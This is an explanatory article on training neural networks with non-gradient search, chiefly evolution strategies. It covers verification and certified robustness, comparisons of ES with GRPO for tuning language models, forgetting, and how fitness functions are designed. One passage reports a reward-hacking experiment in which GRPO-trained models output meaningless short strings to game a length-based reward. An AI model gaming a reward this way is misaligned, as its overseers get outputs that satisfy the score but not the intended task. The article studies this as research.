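# Non-gradient search for training neural networks toward robustness and verifiable properties

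## What is non-gradient search, and why use it on a neural network?

Non-gradient search is a family of methods that train or alter a neural network using only scores of candidate networks, without the derivative of the score. These methods include random search, genetic algorithms, particle swarm optimisation and evolution strategies. Gradient-based training takes far less computation for most purposes, and engineers use it by default. Non-gradient search becomes attractive when the quality they want from a network is measured only as pass or fail, such as by a proof or a test, because that result provides no useful gradient.

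A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training means choosing the weights, usually by gradient descent. This method needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on example data are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that would lower the loss.

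The backpropagation algorithm computes this list. It runs the network forward to get the loss, then works backward from the output, applying the chain rule of calculus at each operation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) treats backpropagation as a special case of a technique that works on numerical programs in general, including those with loops and branches.

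### The search loop

All non-gradient methods share one loop. The method proposes candidates, each of which is a network or one setting of its weights or structure. A fitness function scores each candidate. The method then selects the better candidates, or weights all of them by score, and uses the result to propose the next set. The candidates in one round are called the population. The search receives only scores from the fitness function, so the system under test can contain parts that have no derivative. *An Educated Guess* (2026) extends this approach to physical systems.

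Random search is the simplest version of the loop. It adds a random change to the best weights found so far and keeps the change only if the score improves. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) traces methods of this kind, which search directly on function values, back to the early 1960s.

A genetic algorithm keeps a group of good candidates as parents. It makes new candidates by mutation, which changes a parent's weights at random, and optionally by recombination, which splices together the weights of two parents. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a genetic algorithm with mutation alone trained networks of up to about four million weights.

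Particle swarm optimisation keeps the same candidates from round to round and moves them. Each candidate has a position, which is its current weights, and a velocity. Its next velocity combines the old one with two pulls of random strength, one toward the best position it has visited and one toward the best position any candidate in the swarm has found.

An evolution strategy, as the term is used here, keeps a single central network. It makes many copies of that network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and moves the central weights toward the noise that scored well. It then discards the copies. Low-scoring copies are also useful because their scores help show which directions to avoid.

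### Why a gradient can be useless

For example, a network might have one weight, w, and output wx − 1 for an input x. It scores 1 if its output for x = 2 is positive and 0 otherwise, so it passes when w is above 0.5. At w = 0.3, the output is −0.4 and the score is 0. Raising w to 0.301 leaves the score at 0. The derivative of the score is therefore zero, and gradient descent doesn't change w, even though raising it by just over 0.2 would make the network pass.

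The same thing happens in networks of any size. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) illustrates this with the 0/1 loss, which counts wrong answers. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent stays at its starting point. Where the count changes, it jumps, so the gradient does not exist there.

Random search does not have this problem with the one-weight network. If the noise around w = 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.2, 15.9% of candidates land above 0.5 and pass, so a population of 30 contains at least one success more than 99% of the time. An evolution strategy can get a slope from the same noise. At w = 0.31 the pass rate is 17.1%, so the average score rises smoothly with w even though each score is 0 or 1. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, state the general result that averaging over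 a smooth distribution of candidates gives an objective with a derivative, even where the fitness function is discontinuous.

When every candidate in a round fails, the scores are all equal, so they provide no information about where to search next with any of the four methods. In the example, a candidate generated from w = −0.5 needs noise of five standard deviations to pass, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries.

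When a score is flat, gradient training can replace it with a surrogate, a different loss that has a slope and tends to fall as the true score improves. For the one-weight network, the hinge loss works. It is max(0, 1 − output) when the right answer is positive. At w = 0.3 it equals 1.4 and falls by 2 for each unit of w, so two gradient steps with a step size of 0.1 bring w to 0.7, past the threshold. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives a similar justification for the square loss, since a network that brings it to zero on the training set also makes no classification errors there. Search has little to offer where a good surrogate exists, but some researchers have still used it to reduce the error count directly. The method in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) picks 128 input features at random, tries shifting the weight of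 each in turn by a fixed amount, and keeps the shift that reduces the error most.

The case for search is stronger when a goal has no convenient surrogate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, the goal is for a language model's direct answer to a question to agree with its separate answer about whether it knows the answer. The score depends on how the two outputs relate, but ordinary training treats the two questions as independent examples, so the paper uses an evolution strategy. Gradient training would also be possible with a joint loss on the probabilities of both answers, but someone would have to design that loss, whereas the search only needs to compare the answers.

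### Three ways of checking a property

A property is a statement about a network that can be true or false, or true to a degree. How a search can use a property depends a good deal on how it is checked.

Many properties, such as accuracy on a test set and violation rate, are measured on sampled inputs. The violation rate is the fraction of a stated input region on which the network breaks a rule, and a tester can estimate it by drawing inputs at random. Sampling takes little compute and works on any network, but it misses rare failures. If one input in a million breaks the rule, 10,000 random samples will show no violation about 99% of the time. An adversarial attack, which deliberately searches for bad inputs, is better at finding them. However, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) stress in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that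 an attack that finds nothing does not prove that the property holds.

Structural properties, such as the number of connections, can be measured without running the network on any inputs. A program can count connections exactly with very little computation. The count is also as flat as any pass/fail score. Shrinking a weight from 0.2 to 0.1 doesn't change it, because a connection is removed only when its weight is exactly zero.

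The most demanding properties cover every input in a region, which usually contains infinitely many points. They require a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for all those inputs at once. Brix and colleagues give the problem a standard form that specifies the allowed inputs and the permitted outputs. The verifier must either prove that every allowed input leads to a permitted output or produce a counterexample.

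Adversarial robustness fits this form. A classifier is adversarially robust at an input x, within a radius ε, if it gives the correct class for every input x′ that differs from x by at most ε. In the most common version, the limit applies to each coordinate separately, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε. A network can be correct at x without being robust there. With w = 0.6, the one-weight network outputs 0.2 at x = 2, which passes, but within a radius of 0.5 it fails, because its output at x = 1.5 is −0.1. It is robust within that radius only if w is above two thirds.

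Robustness to weight noise is a separate property. A network has it if adding random noise of a stated size to its weights, with the inputs fixed, leaves its score nearly the same. Both w = 0.51 and w = 1.1 pass the original test at x = 2. Under weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, w = 0.51 passes only 52% of the time, while w = 1.1 passes 99.9% of the time. Robustness to weight noise is measured by averaging over random samples of the noise, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the single worst input.

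A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, though it may fail to prove a true one. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) calls a sound verifier complete if it also proves every true property, so that "not verified" always means a counterexample exists. Some sound methods in the survey are probabilistic, with a small stated chance of error such as 0.1%.

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, attacks fool it on 30 of those, and a verifier proves 45 of the remaining 60 safe. Its certified accuracy is 45%, and its true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60% because the other 15 images are unresolved. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the highest certified accuracy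 on the leaderboard that Li and colleagues kept until August 2022 was 40.06%, for changes of up to 8/255 of the full brightness range.

### Why exact verification is hard

Deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves this in two steps. First, it shows that the problem is in NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. Second, it shows that the problem is as hard as any in NP by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three terms.

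The translation gives each variable an input that is close to 0 or 1. For each clause it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms. This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds up these values. The original formula has a solution if and only if some input makes the total equal the number of clauses, so a fast exact verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly, and through it every problem in NP. No known algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

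The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either active or at zero. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. A quick verifier might track only the range of each unit. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never active together. If the property is "the output stays below 1.5", this verifier is sound but can't prove the property, even though it is true. Splitting the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 fixes the bound but creates two sub-problems. With n ReLUs the number of cases can reach 2ⁿ, and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their verifier had 300 each. Katz and colleagues could still prove several properties, such as that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, because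 many of the ReLUs never needed splitting.

Practical verifiers therefore start from a relaxation, a simplified description of the network that gives guaranteed but possibly loose bounds. Brix and colleagues report that the leading tools in the 2021 and 2022 competitions split the problem into easier pieces until the bounds were tight enough. By 2022, the benchmarks included networks of up to 140 million weights. The trade-off between speed and tightness remains, however. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius.

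In any search that uses a verifier's verdict as its score, the score depends on both the network and how well the verifier's bounds fit it. Li and colleagues found that networks trained to suit one kind of verifier often do badly under another.

### The price of giving up gradients

Evaluating a candidate returns a single number, while backpropagation returns one for every weight. According to Baydin and colleagues, backpropagation takes less computation than six evaluations of the function, and typically about as much as two or three, however many weights there are. Getting the same numbers by nudging each weight in turn would take about a billion evaluations for a network with a billion weights.

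Using random directions does not generally avoid the need for this many evaluations. For smooth convex functions, which have a single valley, the methods that Gasnikov and colleagues survey need about n times as many function evaluations as a comparable gradient method needs gradients, where n is the number of weights. When n is large, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the steepest slope, so the estimates are noisy and the steps must be small. A matching lower bound shows that, over a wide range of target accuracies, no method that uses only function values can avoid the factor of n.

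Neural network losses are not convex, and measurements of how much computation non-gradient search needs on them vary enormously. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. The largest run reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a backpropagation baseline of a different design with the same batch size, but it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. Qiu and colleagues used a population of only 30 to improve already trained models with billions of weights. One possible explanation is that such a model has a low effective dimension, meaning that only a few directions in weight space matter for the new task. Gasnikov and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and it does not follow from their theorems.

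Non-gradient search has hardware advantages that partly offset its drawbacks. It needs only forward passes, so it doesn't have to store their intermediate results for a backward pass, as backpropagation does. The work is also easy to divide among machines. In Sarkar and colleagues' setup, each worker sends the others a single score, and all of them rebuild the noise from shared random seeds.

The length of each evaluation matters as much as the number of evaluations. A search with a population of 30 over 100 rounds calls the fitness function 3,000 times. If each call runs a verifier for one minute, the search takes 50 hours of computation, which is a strong reason to use a fast verifier with loose bounds instead of an exact one.

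## How does an evolution strategy train a large network, and is the result robust?

Qiu and colleagues tuned language models with a plain evolution strategy (ES). Below, θ stands for the network's current weights, d for the number of weights, N for the population size, σ for the scale of the noise and α for the step size. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw N noise vectors, ε₁ to ε_N. Each contains one random number per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
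2. Score each noisy copy of the network: Rᵢ = R(θ + σεᵢ).
3. Normalise the scores. Subtract the population's mean score from each Rᵢ and divide by the population's standard deviation. The result, Zᵢ, is positive for copies that beat the average and negative for the rest.
4. Replace θ with θ + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N).

For example, let the −1 in the earlier one-weight network become a second weight, b, so that the output is wx + b. The test at x = 2 stays the same, and at w = 0.3 and b = −1 the network fails it with an output of −0.4. With σ = 0.2 and a population of four, one round might look like this:

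| Noise for w, b | Copy's w, b | Output at x = 2 | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| −0.5, 1 | 0.2, −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.5, −1 | 0.4, −1.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| −1, −0.5 | 0.1, −1.1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.58 |

Multiplying each noise vector by its Z and averaging gives 0.58 for w and 0.29 for b. With α = 0.2, the new weights are about w = 0.416 and b = −0.942, and the output at x = 2 is about −0.11. The central network still fails, but the share of all possible noisy copies that pass has risen from 19% to 40%.

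### The update as a gradient

The method improves that share. Let J(θ) be the average of R(θ + σε) over all noise. Each copy's weights, x = θ + σε, then follow a bell-shaped distribution p(x) centred on θ, and J(θ) is the integral of R(x)p(x). Since θ appears only in p, differentiating J requires the derivative of p but not of R. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(x)(x − θ)/σ², which equals p(x)ε/σ. The gradient of J is therefore the average of R(θ + σε)ε, divided by σ.

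Sampling N noise vectors gives an estimate of this average. Subtracting the mean score reduces the variance of the estimate. It doesn't change the expected direction, because the noise averages to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores and dropping the factor 1/σ change only the length of the step. The result is the update in step 4.

This averaging is Gaussian smoothing, which certified training can also apply to a loss computed from a verifier's bounds.

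The noise must be large enough for smoothing to have an effect. Sarkar and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient of R if the typical length of the noise, σ√d, shrinks toward zero as d grows. With a pass/fail score, that gradient is usually zero because very small noise never moves the score across the threshold.

### Why the average favours flat regions

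The average is high only if the neighbours of θ score well too. Suppose a score is 10 on a narrow peak within 0.05 of one value of a weight, 6 on a plateau within 2 of another, distant value, and 0 everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, the average at the centre of the peak is only 0.8, because 92% of the noisy copies miss the peak. The average at the centre of the plateau is almost exactly 6, so the plateau is better by this measure.

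For a smooth score near a peak, J(θ) is approximately R(θ) − σ²C/2, where C is the total downward curvature, summed over all directions in weight space. Sharp peaks have a large C, so the penalty σ²C/2 lowers J more there. The penalty affects the search direction only where C varies with θ.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this preference appears in practice. A finite-difference method estimates the slope at a single point by making tiny changes to the weights. On a two-dimensional landscape with a ridge that rises but narrows, finite differences followed the ridge to the end, while ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because too many of its copies landed off the ridge. On another landscape, ES with σ = 0.18 crossed a gap where the score was zero, because some copies landed on the far side.

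Optimising an average can produce a central network that scores badly, as a third landscape shows. It was a hill whose summit had been flattened to a score of zero. ES with σ = 0.16 settled in the middle of the zero region, because the higher-scoring ring around it gave the perturbed copies their best average there. The central network, which an engineer would deploy, had the lowest possible score.

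The larger test used a simulated humanoid robot learning to walk, controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues trained ten networks with ES, ten with a genetic algorithm and ten with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and chose networks of similar skill. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each and divided the median copy's score by the original's. At σ = 0.02, the noise level used in the ES training, the ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. They also held up better than the genetic algorithm's networks did at σ = 0.00224, the much smaller noise level used in the genetic algorithm's training.

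This is good evidence that ES can produce robustness to weight noise, at least in small networks. The experimenters took σ from earlier work that had chosen it for performance, so they did not tune it for this test. However, the TRPO networks were trained without weight noise. When the loss is differentiable, gradient training can optimize the same average by adding fresh noise to the weights before each backward pass.

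*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) is compatible with Lehman and colleagues' argument about what large noise does, although it appears to contradict it. The paper proves that, as the population grows, subtracting the central network's score from every copy's score makes no difference to the update. The finite differences in that proof use the same noise as ES, and the noise need not be tiny.

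### Weight noise and changed inputs

Robustness to weight noise does not imply adversarial robustness. For example, suppose the earlier network wx + b has w = 10 and b = 0, and its output should be positive at x = 0.1, where it is 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both weights makes it fail only about once in three million tries, since multiplying by the small input shrinks the error in w. Yet lowering the input by 0.15 changes the output to −0.5. The large weight makes the network sensitive to changes in its input, and adding noise to the weights barely tests this sensitivity.

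Lehman and colleagues suggested that networks robust to weight noise might also tolerate other kinds of noise, but did not test this. Qiu and colleagues state that ES makes language models more robust to adversarial attacks, but they cite earlier work for this and run no adversarial attacks themselves. Neither paper shows that robustness to weight noise brings robustness to adversarial attacks, so an ES-trained network still needs its own adversarial tests or robustness proofs.

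### Tuning language models with a population of 30

Earlier ES experiments used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues tuned every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, using a population of N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 throughout. Each copy always chose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so differences in score came only from the weights. The program rebuilt the noise from random seeds one layer at a time, which kept memory use close to that of running the model.

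The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The baselines were two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). ES varies the model's weights, whereas GRPO samples several answers to a question from one model, scores them, and uses backpropagation to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely.

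All methods scored the same total number of answers in training. These are the percentages of test problems solved, with the better of two GRPO settings for each model:

| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
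| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES outperformed the other methods on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run and used a single setting for ES. In most cases ES matched the other methods with less than a fifth as many scored answers.

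A second experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the designer did not want. Qiu and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, whether or not they were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model. A stronger penalty stopped this. Models trained with ES showed no hacking, even without a penalty.

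The experiment also used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities had changed from the original model's. The best ES setting reached a mean reward of 0.919 with a divergence of 0.813, compared with 0.911 and 1.591 for the best GRPO setting that did not hack the reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked solution is usually fragile, so copies with noise added to their weights score badly and the averaged update moves away from it.

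That explanation is plausible, but the test is small. The training set had two prompts, one of them "Solve: 3 + 5 =", and the test set had eight. A hack that works across a broad region of weight space would also have a high average, and nothing in the ES update would discourage it.

### How ES compares with GRPO

Later comparisons do not reproduce ES's large advantage on Countdown. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' ES code against a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES reached 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%. With Llama-3.2-1B, ES reached 15.2%, close to the earlier figure, but GRPO reached 37.6%, more than twice its earlier score. The two papers measured accuracy differently, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but a weak GRPO baseline probably accounts for much of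 the original gap.

On three other mathematics tasks, Abdi and colleagues found ES and GRPO within about four points of each other, with GRPO usually ahead. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and reports average scores of 72.07% for plain ES and 73.26% for GRPO. Its own version of ES, which weights problems according to difficulty and replays selected ones, reached 73.53%. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found ES ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four of its tasks after 300 rounds. Across these studies, the two methods are roughly level in accuracy.

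ES and GRPO differ more in the variety of answers they preserve. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared the two methods using equal computation and measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. GRPO gained more on average at K = 1, but ES did better at K = 16 and K = 32. After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the untuned model at both larger values of K in 15 of 18 comparisons. According to Ba and colleagues, *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) found a similar pattern.

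One reason may be that different noisy copies succeed on different problems. If two copies solve a problem with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and each gives one answer, at least one is correct 91% of the time, compared with 75% for two answers from a single model with probability 0.5. Training keeps only the central network, however, so Ba and colleagues' proof also requires the updated centre to retain enough of the population's advantage.

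### Forgetting

The sharpest criticism of ES is that it damages abilities outside the training task. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. With ES, the model neared its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds. Its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its peak, whereas with GRPO it stayed stable.

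Hoy and colleagues trained a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model on four tasks in succession, with 100 ES rounds on each. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while that of the model trained with GRPO rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. With 300 ES rounds per task, the model lost much more of what it had learned on the earlier tasks.

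The two methods also change the weights very differently. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, the ES weights moved 87 to 107 times as far from the original model as the GRPO weights, in nearly perpendicular directions. GRPO left about 88% of weights almost unchanged, while ES left only 2% to 4%. Yet when the researchers averaged the two sets of weights in various proportions, accuracy never collapsed.

Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in weight space don't affect the score, so the noise along them never fully cancels and builds up over the rounds. After T rounds, the expected squared distance is α²dT/N, where d is the number of weights. With α = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 rounds and N = 30, this predicts a distance of about 87. They measured 87.28 after the first task.

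Researchers disagree about whether this drift causes the forgetting. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and spread of the updates. Ba and colleagues found that a small share of the larger weight changes produced the gain on the task, and that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets, and both studies that found forgetting did use only 200 examples per task. Hoy and colleagues take a middle position, that random movement does little harm up to some distance, beyond which the model's general abilities decline. Their formula suggests two remedies. Stopping when the task score levels off avoids needless drift, and quadrupling the population halves the distance but takes four times the computation.

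A model given a new property with ES needs to be retested for its old ones, because the random part of the update changes nearly every weight and the fitness function protects only the properties it measures.

### Why 30 candidates can be enough

Thirty noise vectors cannot give an accurate gradient in billions of dimensions. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) split each update into a part along the true gradient and a part perpendicular to it. On a score with a constant slope, the part along the gradient has an expected length of α for any population size N. The perpendicular part has a length of about α√(d/N), where d is the number of weights. With seven billion weights and N = 30, the network moves about 15,000 units perpendicular to the gradient for every unit along it.

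Sideways movement does harm only if the score curves downward in those directions. The expected gain from one update is approximately

αgρ − α²C/(2N),

where g is the steepness of the slope and ρ is the correlation between a copy's score and how far its noise points uphill. C is again the total downward curvature. The population size appears only in the second term, the cost of the sideways movement. Once N is large enough to make that cost small, adding candidates brings little further gain. In Dailey and colleagues' tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain levelled off at a population of about 30.

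The number of weights affects the computation needed only through C. If the score has a curvature of 1 in a thousand directions and is flat in all others, C is 1,000 regardless of the number of weights. If a network with seven billion weights has that curvature in every direction, C is seven million times larger and a population of 30 is far too small.

Several findings suggest that pretrained language models resemble the first case. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that tuning a model within a small number of dimensions can work as well as tuning all its weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026), which studies how random guessing near pretrained weights can find improvements, cites other work in which a few directions accounted for most of the gain. Ba and colleagues also found that larger pretrained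 models need smaller populations. The lower bound in Gasnikov and colleagues' survey is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with these findings.

However, when Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from random weights, a population of two did much worse than large populations.

Dailey and colleagues also found that, partway through training, all 30 noisy copies often scored below the central network, yet the central network kept improving. This is possible because noise vectors in a very large space have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Normalising the scores removes this shared drop and leaves the differences between better and worse directions. The update then moves the central network a much shorter distance than the noise moved the copies. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, the drop in score due to curvature is 120 times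 smaller for an update than for a single copy.

Reducing the noise from σ = 0.001 to σ = 0.0001 produced better copies, some of which beat the centre, but the differences between copies were mostly random and training progressed much more slowly. ES worked best at the larger noise level, where a genetic algorithm that accepts only improved copies would be stuck.

These tests also complicate the claim that ES finds robust weights. Before tuning, noise at σ = 0.001 left the average Sudoku score of a seven-billion-weight model largely unchanged. After 500 rounds, the same noise pushed scores several standard deviations below the central network's. ES optimises the average score of the noisy copies, which can rise even as the gap between them and the central network widens, for instance if the central network's score goes from 10 to 80 and the copies' average from 10 to 60. Dailey and colleagues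 ran this test only on ES-trained models, so it doesn't show whether GRPO-trained models are more fragile. The robustness advantage that Lehman and colleagues measured in a walking robot's controller therefore remains unconfirmed for language models.

### Larger populations through low-rank noise

Graphics processors work best when many inputs share the same weights. Large populations are slow on them when each copy of the network has its own full set of noise, because the processor must then fetch different weights for every copy. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, avoids this by giving the noise a simpler structure.

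For a weight matrix M with m rows and n columns, EGGROLL draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows. Each has r columns, and r can be as small as 1. The noise is E = ABᵀ/√r. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with r = 1, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The layer's output for an input row u becomes

uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ.

The first term uses the same matrix M for the whole population, so the chip can compute it efficiently for all copies at once. The second term takes little compute. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it, and was about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES for billion-weight models with large populations.

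The update can be more complex than any one copy's simple noise because it adds up noise from many copies. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update's error relative to ordinary ES shrinks in proportion to 1/r when the score is bounded. They also prove that r = 1 suffices as the number of weights grows, but only if the noise shrinks fast enough. Under those conditions ES approaches the ordinary gradient, so this second guarantee does not cover the larger noise that steers ES toward flat regions.

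In practice r = 1 worked well. Across 16 reinforcement learning environments, EGGROLL beat ordinary ES on seven, roughly matched it on seven and did worse on two. On Countdown, with the same hardware and running time, it brought a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35% accuracy, against 23% for GRPO, partly because it could run 1,024 answers in parallel on one processor, compared with 64 for GRPO. The researchers also used EGGROLL to tune a model whose weights were stored as 8-bit integers. Integer weights can't take the small continuous changes that an ordinary gradient step makes, but ES can still score copies of the model. After conversion to integers, the model could not solve any GSM8K problems, and tuning enabled it to solve some again.

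## How is a property turned into a fitness function?

The designer of a fitness function has to decide how finely to grade the property, which inputs to test, and how to balance the property against ordinary task performance. Each choice can change which network the search keeps.

This example uses four invented classifiers and a safety rule that covers four regions of the input space. The margin in a region is how far the classifier's worst output there stays inside the rule's limit, and it is negative if the classifier breaks the rule. The total violation is the sum of the sizes of the negative margins.

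| Candidate | Accuracy | Margins in the four regions | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 3 |
| B | 91% | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 97% | 9, 9, −3, −3 | 6 |
| D | 80% | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 |

### Pass/fail or graded scores

Under a pass/fail score, D ranks first because it is the only one that satisfies the rule in every region. Until the search finds D, the other three tie at 0, even though B is close to passing. Graded scores can separate these three, but the ranking depends on which score is used. A ranks first on the share of regions passed (75%), B on the worst margin (−0.5) and C on the average margin (3).

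The average margin is a poor choice here because C would score highest even with D in the population. C's large surplus in two regions would offset its violations in the other two. Counting only the violations avoids this.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which gives advice on evolving programs with language models, recommends smooth scores because they let a search improve in small steps. But a smooth score may also have a usable gradient, as the hinge loss does, so a graded score strengthens the case for search mainly when it comes from a procedure without a useful derivative, such as counting passed tests.

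### Average or worst case

An average score, such as the violation rate, can look excellent even when a rare failure remains. A worst-case score shows that failure but leaves out all other results, so A and C tie with a worst margin of −3 even though C breaks the rule in twice as many regions. When the worst margin is estimated from samples, extra tests can lower it but never raise it, so candidates need the same number of tests for a fair comparison.

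The choice of tests can make a search improve worst-case performance. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) analyses systems in which an agent and a bank of skills evolve together. If the system keeps the skill bank that gives the agent its lowest score, further training raises the agent's minimum score across the banks considered. If it keeps the bank with the highest score, training raises the maximum score but does not protect against the worst case.

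### Fixed or evolving tests

Fixed tests become less informative as candidates improve. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, ran into this problem with sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that puts numbers in order; it is not a neural network. Hillis wanted to sort 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. The best design then known, from 1969, needed 60.

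Hillis scored each candidate by the share of test inputs it sorted correctly. With 65,536 candidates and up to 5,000 generations, the best result needed 65 steps. After the first few generations, nearly all viable candidates passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

Hillis then evolved the tests as well. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a group of 10 to 20 test inputs. It was run on the sorting network at its own position on the grid and scored a point for each input the network failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, the tests that exposed it multiplied. These runs consistently gave better results in less time, with only a few tests per network in each generation. The best network needed 61 steps.

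If a sorting network correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s, it correctly sorts every input, so 65,536 tests are enough to verify a network with 16 inputs. A neural network with continuous inputs has no such finite set of tests. Evolved tests make it harder for a flawed candidate to survive, but they do not replace a verifier.

Tests can also become so hard that every candidate fails them, which makes the scores equal again. *EvolveCoder* (2026), which evolves tests for programs written by language models, removes tests that do little to separate the programs. It also removes tests that fewer than 10% of programs pass, because these are often faulty. This second filter is risky for a safety property, since a valid test that almost every candidate fails may reveal a real weakness.

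Adversarial training, the gradient-based counterpart to evolving tests, uses gradients to find a damaging change to each training input, then trains the network on the changed inputs. Evolving tests requires only scores, so it also works when the test is a program or simulation with no derivative.

### Combining the property with the task

D obeys the rule, but it is wrong on a fifth of its ordinary inputs. The most common way to balance the two goals is a weighted penalty:

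score = accuracy − R × total violation.

The weight R sets how heavily a violation is penalized. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, showed that the result is sensitive to this weight. The task was to design a welded beam at the lowest cost under five constraints, with 50 runs of a genetic algorithm for each weight. With R = 1, 13 runs never found a design that met all the constraints, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With large weights, every run found a design that met the constraints, but its best design usually cost over 50% more than the best known one. The first acceptable design scored so much better than the rest that its copies took over the population.

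Deb's alternative has no weight. It compares candidates in pairs by three rules:

1. A candidate that meets every constraint beats one that does not.
2. If both meet every constraint, the one with the better task score wins.
3. If neither does, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

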